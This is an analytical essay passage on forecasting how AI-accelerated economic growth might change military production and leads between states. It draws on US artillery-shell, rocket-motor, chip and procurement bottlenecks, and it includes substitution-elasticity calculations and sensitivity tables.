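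Davidson also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Even a fast-growing economy eventually approaches the limits of technology, and slower countries can then catch up unless the leader has already claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials. He is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources. The argument matters for the distant future but has little bearing on an arsenal ten years from now.

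Davidson's calculation for a single company is more useful for judging the speeds involved. Suppose a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires \$1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has \$400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely immediately after AGI, though he later added that it was more plausible if AI software first improved itself rapidly. If everyone else's capital stood still, the company would need 8.6 years if it doubled its capital yearly. At 30 percent annual growth, it would need 23 years, which would give governments ample time to intervene.

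### How fast technology would spread

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing. Countries behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leading country had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly for this reason. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, was enough by itself to make such systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can also take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

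The location of factories makes diffusion even harder to stop. AI systems are most valuable when they can direct workers and machines, most of which are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. In Davidson's example, an American AI system shows German workers how to use German factories to build robots, which then build the next generation of robots in Germany. The American company might keep most of the profit, but the factories would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. For a weapons projection, location may matter more than ownership, because a government at war can take control of the plants on its territory.

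To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, and accept lower output for a larger share of the world's total. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian states, as it already does to some extent with export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

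The effect of diffusion depends on how long copying takes. Suppose productivity in the leading country grows at a yearly rate g, and other countries adopt each advance L years later. The leader is then (1 + g)^L times as productive as they are. With 3 percent growth and a five-year lag, the leader is 1.16 times as productive. If growth rises to 30 percent and the lag stays at five years, the ratio rises to 3.7. But if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, to about seven months, the ratio is again only 1.16.

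A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that the lag would hardly shrink. If one country's economy ran at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would replace the human researchers who now carry secrets between organisations.

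Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Copying is easier than inventing because a copier starts with a finished product and often has published information. The critic accepted this for countries with equally capable AI, but was describing a country that alone had superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for months or years. Davidson granted that a six-month lead during a burst of AI progress could make copying too slow. But he added that other countries would have similar AI once the burst ended, and might then have years of industrial growth to catch up.

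The disagreement is therefore about whether the leader's industry can grow enough while its AI is still ahead. To rise from a quarter of world output to half in six months, a country would have to triple its output while everyone else stood still, which requires a doubling time of under four months from the first day. Binder expects the first doubling after full automation to take four to five years. On his estimates, the leader would still be at the start of its transition period when the others obtained similar AI, so Davidson has the stronger argument. His argument would be weaker if the leader could sabotage its rivals' AI projects and stretch its lead from months to years.

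Diffusion may also help poor countries less than it has in the past. Trammell's interview for Forethought covers why poor countries' catch-up growth could end. One plausible reason is that poor countries have attracted factories with cheap labour, and robots would remove that advantage.

### Whether a lead in years buys better weapons

A state can also lead in the quality of its weapons. Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20–30 years of military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. That is roughly 70–170 Iraqi deaths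 for each coalition death and nearly 100 Iraqi tanks for each coalition tank, though technology was not the only cause.

Aschenbrenner's comparison depends on how much AI speeds up research. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is a little more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 or 30 years of technology, which matches the Gulf War gap. A one-year lead amounts to ten years of technology, and would match that gap only if research ran 20 to 30 times faster than normal.

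MacAskill and Moorhouse give estimates on both sides of that requirement. Their simplest model, which counts only the growth in research effort, yields about 300 years of technological progress in a decade, or 30 times the normal pace. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century or more of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up the most, and fields that depend on long or expensive physical experiments to gain less. Developing a new engine might therefore delay a weapon that also needs new software, even if the software is ready.

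The critic of Davidson's essay had made a more general version of Aschenbrenner's argument in 2019, and later found a serious mistake in it. The critic argued that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year technological lead would often have been enough to defeat any opponent. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, the critic reasoned, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology companies today.

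The mistake was to treat a lead in secret discoveries as a fixed lead in time. Suppose a state has made secret discoveries that its rival would need three years to match at today's pace. If both states then progress ten times faster, the rival can match them in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader has to keep ten times as many discoveries secret. That is hard if most progress comes from published work or from products that anyone can examine. Only a state that makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret can maintain the same lead in years as progress accelerates, much as the leader in Davidson's equation stays three years and four months ahead of its rival.

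Multiplying a lead by ten is valid only if the lead still exists once research has sped up, so a forecaster should not apply it to today's gap between American and Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner doubts that the American lead will last that long without much better security at AI companies, because he expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms. China could then compete through construction. By his account, it added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has.

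A state also has to turn new designs into weapons and train troops to use them. If both states take equally long to do this, the delay reduces the leader's advantage only when engineers must learn from each generation of weapons before designing the next. If a generation now takes ten years, six for research and design and four for testing and fielding, making the research and design ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 years, so military technology advances only 2.2 times faster than before. A three-year lead then equals about six and a half years of progress at the old pace, far less than the Gulf War gap. This limit applies to a new type of submarine, but probably much less to software for existing drones, which an army can update without building anything new.

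The claim from Forethought's podcast that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead also depends on output and technology growing together, as they have in the past. But in Binder's main estimate, an automated economy doubles in a year by building more of the same factories. It would have twice as many weapons, though they wouldn't need to be any better. Only growth that comes from new technology can widen a lead in quality.

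### Output ratios and nuclear war

An output ratio compares how much two states can produce. It leaves out the weapons they already own, which lag behind production, as well as each state's allies, geography and willingness to take losses. These omissions matter most if both states have nuclear weapons, because the weaker one may need only a few of its warheads to get through.

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. But in his own example of missile defence, Iran attacked Israel with 300 missiles and the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. If the remaining three had carried nuclear warheads, they could have been enough to destroy Israel's largest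 cities. A tenfold industrial advantage could pay for many more interceptors, but it cannot guarantee that they would stop every warhead.

Specialists have not settled whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. It also cites others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The paper describes the effects of superintelligence on international relations as very hard to predict, and compares speculation about disarming a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

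Fearon's argument is more useful for a ten-year projection at 20 or 30 percent growth. Under those conditions the leader has a few times its rival's output, and the rival can use its own growing industry to build decoys, new launchers and more warheads. Aschenbrenner's argument depends much more on inventions that nobody has made yet than on the number of factories.

A growing lead could also provoke a war before it became decisive, since states that feared a rival's coming advantage have attacked first in the past. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China is likely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively, and that competition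 over AI could add to the danger in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Miscalculation makes this risk worse. An intelligence agency can count missiles and planes, but the capabilities of an AI system are much harder to measure, so two governments could each believe that they would win. The slow start of an industrial explosion adds to the temptation to fight early. In the illustration of two economies that begin two years apart, the leader is only 17 percent larger when its rival starts and about three times as large eight years later. A rival that expected to fall that far behind would have its best chance of winning in the early years, when the two countries' outputs were still close.

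## Testing bottlenecks and sensitivity to assumptions

An economy ten times the size of another can build ten times as many weapons only if its arms factories can get enough of every input. A missile without a rocket motor is useless, however many airframes the country can make. To test a projection, a forecaster can assume that the supply of one input grows more slowly than the rest of the economy and see how much of the projected growth in weapons output remains.

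### When one input grows slowly

Suppose the economy grows 30 percent a year for ten years, reaching 13.8 times its starting size, while explosives production grows only 5 percent a year, reaching 1.6 times its starting level. If every weapon needs a fixed amount of explosive, weapons output can also reach only 1.6 times its starting level.

Manufacturers can usually adjust to some extent. They might use a different filling, or the army might buy more accurate weapons that need less explosive per target. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which use of an input falls, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. If explosives double in price relative to everything else, manufacturers with an elasticity of 0.5 use about 29 percent less explosive for each unit of other inputs. At an elasticity of 1 they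 use half as much, and at 0 they cannot change the mix.

The standard formula for output with two inputs is

W = (w × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × Y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

W is weapons output, E is the supply of explosives and Y is the supply of everything else, each as a multiple of its starting level. The input weight w is the share of a weapon's cost that goes on explosives at the start, here 0.1. The result is a kind of average of E and Y, and the lower the elasticity, the closer it lies to the smaller of the two. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula simplifies to

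W = 1 / (0.1/1.63 + 0.9/13.8) = 7.9

As the elasticity approaches 1, it becomes 1.63^0.1 × 13.8^0.9 = 11.1. The table adds two more cases, all of them illustrations.

| Elasticity of substitution | Weapons output after five years (start = 1) | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| No slow input | 3.7 | 13.8 |

Raising the elasticity of substitution from 0 to 0.5 increases output after ten years almost fivefold, while going from 0.5 to 1 adds only another 40 percent. But even at an elasticity of 0.5, the explosives shortage gets worse with time. Explosives grow from 10 percent of a weapon's cost to 48 percent after ten years, and by then weapons output is growing only about 17 percent a year.

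The elasticity also depends on how long manufacturers have to adjust. A factory cannot change its inputs within a month, but its engineers may be able to test and approve substitutes within a few years. A five-year projection should therefore use a lower elasticity than a ten-year one. At an elasticity of 0, an input can limit output however small its share of the cost, so a shortage of a part that makes up 1 percent of a missile's price can hold up production of every missile that uses it.

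### The American shell shortage

US production of 155 mm artillery shells is a well-documented case of a bottleneck. The country made about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Pentagon set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Output was only 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), as reported by Altman (2026) in *New \$500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The Army had spent \$4.5 billion on shell production by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

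Production therefore grew 26 percent a year for four years, but the goal required 71 percent. Denain and Rivière's surge rate of 70 percent a year covers American and European shells together, so a forecaster should not expect American factories alone to match it. Lockheed Martin's output of Patriot interceptors also grew about 26 percent a year over the two years to 2025. Even in a slow economy, urgent demand increased output of both weapons about as fast as Cotra's transformative AI would grow the whole economy.

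One plant forges a shell's metal body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (Army Times, 2026) reports that inspectors concluded metal parts were the limiting factor. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but the three plants now making bodies can reach only 71,000. As in the zero-elasticity case, extra filling capacity can't make up for the missing bodies, so about half of it would stand idle.

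The missing shell bodies were supposed to come from a \$469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas. General Dynamics received the order in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not produced a single acceptable part. The company had adapted machines designed for an older shell to make a longer, heavier one, because those machines were available and the Army expected this to be faster than buying new ones. The company has since agreed to invest more of its own money. Under a plan described by Breaking Defense (2026), Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers another 9,000 by December 2028. If the plan works, the Army will reach its goal 38 months late.

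Officials close to the programme repeatedly expected much higher output. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reported that the Army secretary, at the opening of the Mesquite plant, was confident of reaching 100,000 shells a month by the end of the year. A year later, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that the Army would miss its goal by only a few months. At 36,000 shells a month, the Army would make 432,000 in a year. The Army had put output at 40,000 a month in June 2025, so either production fell afterwards or the two figures were counted differently.

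Roaten reports that an Army official saw the slow start of explosives and propellant production as a continuing challenge, but metal parts, which the new plant was meant to supply, turned out to be the tighter limit. A forecaster who had modelled only a shortage of explosives could have predicted the shortfall correctly for the wrong reason.

Three years is a reasonable allowance for delay in a weapons programme that needs new plants. After a 38-month delay, planned output at any given date is 1.8 times actual output if growth is 20 percent a year, 2.3 times if growth is 30 percent, and 9 times if output doubles every year.

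Full automation would remove part of the problem. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026), a Pentagon official put the number of unfilled defence manufacturing jobs at more than 400,000, and robots could do that work. But the Army had promoted the Mesquite plant as highly automated, and it failed because its machines did not suit the product. Better AI engineers might have noticed the mismatch in 2022, though the Army already knew the plan was risky and accepted the risk for speed.

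The shortage affects the arsenal much longer than it affects monthly output. Donations, sales, training and testing used up more than 3.6 million shells after February 2022. Replacing them would take over eight years at 36,000 a month, or three years at 100,000, if the Army fired none in the meantime.

### Explosives and rocket motors

Nearly every major American missile uses a solid rocket motor, and the motor makers share a small group of suppliers. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) reports that American Pacific is the only US producer of ammonium perchlorate, a key ingredient of the propellant. In October 2025 an explosion killed 16 people at a Tennessee plant that supplied explosive materials to several motor makers.

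The number of American rocket motor makers fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017. New companies are now entering the business, but the head of L3Harris, one of the remaining two, argues that they will only add to demand for the same nozzles, igniters and motor cases. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but an executive at Anduril, one of the new entrants, also expects shortages if every company expands fully at once.

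More spending can relieve some of these shortages. After L3Harris paid for new tooling, one maker of motor cases increased its monthly output elevenfold, and a nozzle maker raised its capacity 4.5-fold. The whole supply chain expands more slowly because a motor can't leave the factory until every part has arrived. Northrop Grumman, the other large producer, plans to double its motor output over four years, which is growth of 19 percent a year.

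Rumbaugh and Karako's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* also points to fluctuating demand, complicated supply chains and conflicting incentives for government and industry. Missile and motor manufacturers helped fund the study. ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* identifies inspection capacity and specialised workers as further weak points, both of which automation could relieve.

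Robots could also take over dangerous mixing work and build more chemical plants. The raw materials for perchlorate, mainly salt and ammonia, are plentiful, so an automated economy could eventually make as much as it needed. Explosives and motors are therefore more likely to delay a weapons programme by a few years than to limit it permanently. An elasticity of 0.2 seems reasonable for the first five years and 0.5 for ten years, though nobody has measured either.

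### Advanced chips

Missiles and drones need chips, but an automated economy needs many more to run the AI that replaces its workers. The main dispute in the comments on the first part of Binder's series was whether enough chips would be available.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* makes a detailed case for a shortage. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits on chips. ASML makes about 65 of them a year, and customers wait 12–18 months for one. AGI might do the engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and train technicians quickly, but ASML would still wait for its own specialised suppliers, whose factories could not expand that fast. The argument assumes that AGI can do office work but humanoid robots are not yet available.

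The commenter who raised the objection with Binder doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry as complex as chipmaking. The commenter also suggested that the shortage might appear only after several doublings, when the chip industry would have to be many times its present size.

Binder (djbinder on the forum) replied that how fast an economy can grow from its existing factories is a separate question from how fast it could grow with the same technology but a better mix of factories. On the second question, he sees no chip bottleneck, because an economy can make up for long waits by building more chip plants in advance. If lithography machines take 12–18 months to arrive, an economy that doubles yearly has to order enough for 2 to 2.8 times its current needs, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times at 30 percent annual growth.

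He is less certain about the first question. He doubts that chips would hold back the transition, but admits he has not investigated this in detail.

Binder's answer also depends on how much computing AI workers need. At his figure of one \$425,000 server for every 130 workers, replacing the roughly 160 million people in the American workforce would take about \$520 billion of servers, or under 2 percent of a year's GDP. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing, the cost would be \$52 trillion, or more than a year and a half of GDP. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher cost could strongly slow growth, but he expects the cost to fall quickly as AI becomes cheaper to run.

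The two sides are mostly describing different stages. Chips could well be scarce while AI can design factories but robots cannot yet build them. Once robots can make ASML's parts, the chip industry can expand along with everything else. But robots need chips, so a shortage could delay the automation that would end it. Scarce chips are mainly a reason to forecast a later start. As an example, assume chips have a weight of 0.1 in production and an elasticity of substitution with other inputs of 0.5. If chip supply doubles only every two years while other inputs double every year, output after four years is about 12 times its starting level instead of 16.

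### Testing and certification

New suppliers don't help until the military trusts their products. A propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients. If the company that makes the aluminium powder closes, the motor maker has to test the propellant again with a new powder, then possibly the motor and the whole missile, an executive at the rocket company Nammo told Breaking Defense. Helicon, a small company that wants to become the second supplier of a common propellant ingredient, expects this to take 18 months to two years after its funding arrives.

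Manufacturers can also fail tests they expected to pass. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven Conventional Prompt Strike hypersonic missiles a year, against a target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed manufacturing and quality-control problems. It had earlier found that the instructions for building the missile were missing, inconsistent or unclear.

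AI could write better instructions, and robots could follow them exactly. More test stands would let engineers run separate trials at the same time. But some trials have to follow one another, and engineers cannot speed up a test of how propellant ages. If three necessary tests run in sequence and take six months each, an economy growing 30 percent a year becomes 1.5 times larger by the time they finish, and one that doubles yearly becomes 2.8 times larger.

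Fast growth gives a state a reason to test less. Suppose skipping some tests starts production 18 months earlier but raises the share of weapons that fail from 5 to 20 percent. At 30 percent growth, the state's factories produce 25 percent more working weapons in any later year than they would have with full testing, but at 3 percent growth they produce 12 percent fewer. An untested design may also have a flaw that affects every weapon.

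### Procurement rules

Small suppliers can lose months to budget disputes. Helicon was waiting for a promised \$15 million government contract when its chief executive told Breaking Defense that the company might have to consider layoffs if the contract did not arrive and the government shut down again. In ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*, Northrop argues that industry has plenty of room to expand but needs longer contracts to justify the investment. Northrop would profit from such contracts, but Helicon's experience supports the argument.

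The Pentagon has begun to sign multiyear agreements, but Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that critical weapons still take from about two to more than four years to make. Some orders take longer. Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025) reports that interceptors the Pentagon bought in 2021 for the THAAD missile-defence system were not due until April 2027, and that no deliveries to the United States were expected in the nearly four years before that.

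Looser contracting rules do not always speed up weapons production. The Army awarded General Dynamics the Mesquite plant without competition by adding the work to an existing contract for another factory. Officials at that other factory told the inspectors they were concerned about the award, but the Army's contracting office replied that it had received no objections and that the award was proper. A competition would have taken longer, but it might have found a company with suitable machines.

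AI could prepare contracts and check bids in hours, but it would not settle a disagreement in Congress about how much to spend. Procurement delays depend on how threatened a government feels, so a forecaster should assume long ones in peacetime and much shorter ones in a war.

### Imported minerals

The location of mineral supplies is a more immediate concern than the amount in the ground. Indonesia produces roughly 60 percent of the world's nickel, according to Binder's resource estimates. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so producers cannot easily increase cobalt output alone. Lithium reserves would last about 125 years at today's rate of extraction, but a state at war may be unable to import any.

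If a state loses 60 percent of its supply of a mineral that makes up 2 percent of a weapon's cost, the substitution formula implies that weapons output falls by 60 percent with a fixed recipe but by only 3 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. The cost share is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless the forecaster also knows whether engineers can design around the mineral, as they have already done with cobalt in some batteries.

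A stockpile delays a shortage, but for less time in a fast-growing economy. A supply that would last two years at today's rate of use lasts about 19 months if use grows 30 percent a year, and about 15 months if it doubles every year.

Robots could mine poorer ores and build refineries at home, which would remove much of the dependence on imports caused by high labour costs. A state with no deposits of a mineral would still need reliable allies, recycling or a substitute.

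### How much each assumption matters

A tenfold error in conversion or unit cost equals 3.3 doublings of the economy. Growth would take 12.6 years to offset such an error at 20 percent a year, 8.8 years at 30 percent, and 3.3 years if the economy doubled every year. Assuming 30 percent growth instead of 20 makes output after ten years only 2.2 times as large, and the difference takes about 29 years to become tenfold.

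For a projection of a few years, a forecaster learns more from studying arms factories than from debating whether growth will be 20 or 30 percent. The growth rate matters more over several decades, or sooner if slow growth is also possible. If two economies start at the same size, one growing at 30 percent a year will be ten times as large as one growing at 4.5 percent after about ten and a half years.

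The next table gives low, middle and high values for each factor. "Low" always means fewer weapons. The last two columns show how much each value multiplies weapons output when only that factor changes.

| Factor | Low / middle / high | Source | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 4.5% / 20% / 30% | Moll and Imas; Cotra; Davidson | 1.2 / 2.5 / 3.7 | 1.6 / 6.2 / 13.8 |
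| Military share of GDP | 3.2% / 5% / 40% | Proposed US budget for 2027; president's call to NATO allies; US peak in the Second World War | 1 / 1.6 / 12.4 | 1 / 1.6 / 12.4 |
| Equipment share of military budget | 22% / 28% / 50% | US budget for 2026; request for 2027; assumption | 1 / 1.3 / 2.3 | 1 / 1.3 / 2.3 |
| Conversion: share of planned output delivered | 36% / 54% / 100% | Shells (Altman); hypersonic missiles (DefenseScoop); plan fully met | 0.36 / 0.54 / 1 | 0.36 / 0.54 / 1 |
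| Unit cost | Unchanged / 12% lower / 54% lower | Assumption; interceptor request for 2027; Army drone plan | 1 / 1.1 / 2.2 | 1 / 1.1 / 2.2 |
| Delay before weapons output follows the economy | 6 years / 3 years / 8 months | THAAD (Breaking Defense); typical lead time (Stars and Stripes); car-plant conversion (Denain and Rivière) | 0.40 / 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.33 / 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Elasticity of substitution for an input growing 5% a year | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Illustration | 0.51 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.26 / 0.78 / 0.88 |

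The last two rows assume 20 percent growth, and the last also assumes an input weight of 0.1. The growth row leaves out Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed human workers because Binder's factory data cast doubt on it. Including that gain would put the high value after five years at 10 or more.

At five years, military share has the widest range. Governments choose this share, so a forecaster should prepare separate projections for peace and war instead of guessing a value in between. Across their ranges, conversion and unit cost together change output sixfold at both five and ten years. Growth changes output threefold at five years and ninefold at ten, and its effect exceeds the combined effect of conversion and unit cost after about eight years.

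### Why the middle values can mislead

Multiplying the middle values gives weapons output of 1.6 times today's level after five years and about 3.5 times after ten. The high values give nearly 200 times after five years and more than 600 after ten. The low values give less than a tenth of today's output after five years, which makes no sense in a growing economy.

The low result is wrong because the factors depend on one another. In an economy growing 4.5 percent a year, an input that grows 5 percent is not a bottleneck, and a six-year delay lowers output by only about a quarter. Existing factories also keep working when a new one fails.

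The middle result probably counts some failures twice. The shell programme's problems can appear in the table as either a low share of planned output or a long delay, and applying both lowers the forecast twice for the same problems. Higher unit costs may also reflect these problems, since manufacturers charge more when parts are scarce.

Fast growth and good conversion are likely to occur together. Robots that can run a steel mill can probably also forge shell bodies, and a country with many such robots has more engineers and suppliers that its arms plants can draw on. *Engines of Power* gives a historical parallel. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but could not take full advantage of electricity because Russia's electrical industry was weak. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

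Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. In one, automation succeeds, the economy grows 13.8-fold in ten years and arms plants deliver 90 percent of what they plan. In the other, the economy grows 1.6-fold and plants deliver half of what they plan. The average growth factor is 7.7 and the average delivery rate is 70 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a 5.4-fold increase in weapons. The true average is a 6.6-fold increase, because high growth and high delivery rates occur together.

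In other pairs of assumptions, a higher value for one tends to lower the other. A larger military share leaves less to invest in growth, so a projection should not combine the highest share with the highest growth rate for long. Rushing can also lower conversion, as it did at Mesquite.

Using the middle value for every input makes projections too optimistic for weapons that need many parts. Suppose a missile needs parts from five suppliers, each with an 80 percent chance of delivering on time. If their problems are unrelated, the chance that all five deliver on time is only 33 percent, so the missile will probably be late even though each supplier will probably be on time. If the suppliers depend on the same chemical plant or the same few inspectors, they are more likely to succeed or fail together. This raises the chance that all five deliver on time, but it also means more parts are missing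 when something goes wrong.

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by starting with complete scenarios, each combining a date of automation, growth rate, military share and delays that could plausibly occur together. The forecaster can then use the table to change one value at a time.

### Signs of a weak projection

Readers can spot most weak projections without redoing the calculations. Common faults include:

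- The author multiplies an arsenal by a growth rate without giving the price or current output of any weapon.
- Fast growth begins on the day AGI arrives, with no time for industry to retool or for robots to spread.
- Official targets or signed contracts stand in for production. The Army's forecast of a million shells in 2026 was more than twice what its factories were making in March.
- Yearly output appears as if it were the arsenal, so a state that has only just begun to outproduce its rival already seems to dominate it.
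- The leader's economy explodes while the rival's grows 3 percent a year for a decade, and the author gives no reason why the rival could not follow.
- A single scarce input either stops everything or has no effect, because the author never asks how far manufacturers could replace it and how long that would take.
- Output rises in constant prices while unit costs fall in current prices, which counts the same improvement twice.
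- Military spending jumps to a wartime share, but investment, consumption and growth stay as they were.
- Examples from the far end of an industrial explosion, such as 100 billion drones, illustrate what a state could do after ten years of 20 or 30 percent growth.
- The projection ends in one precise number, with no date for full automation and no estimate of how likely it is.
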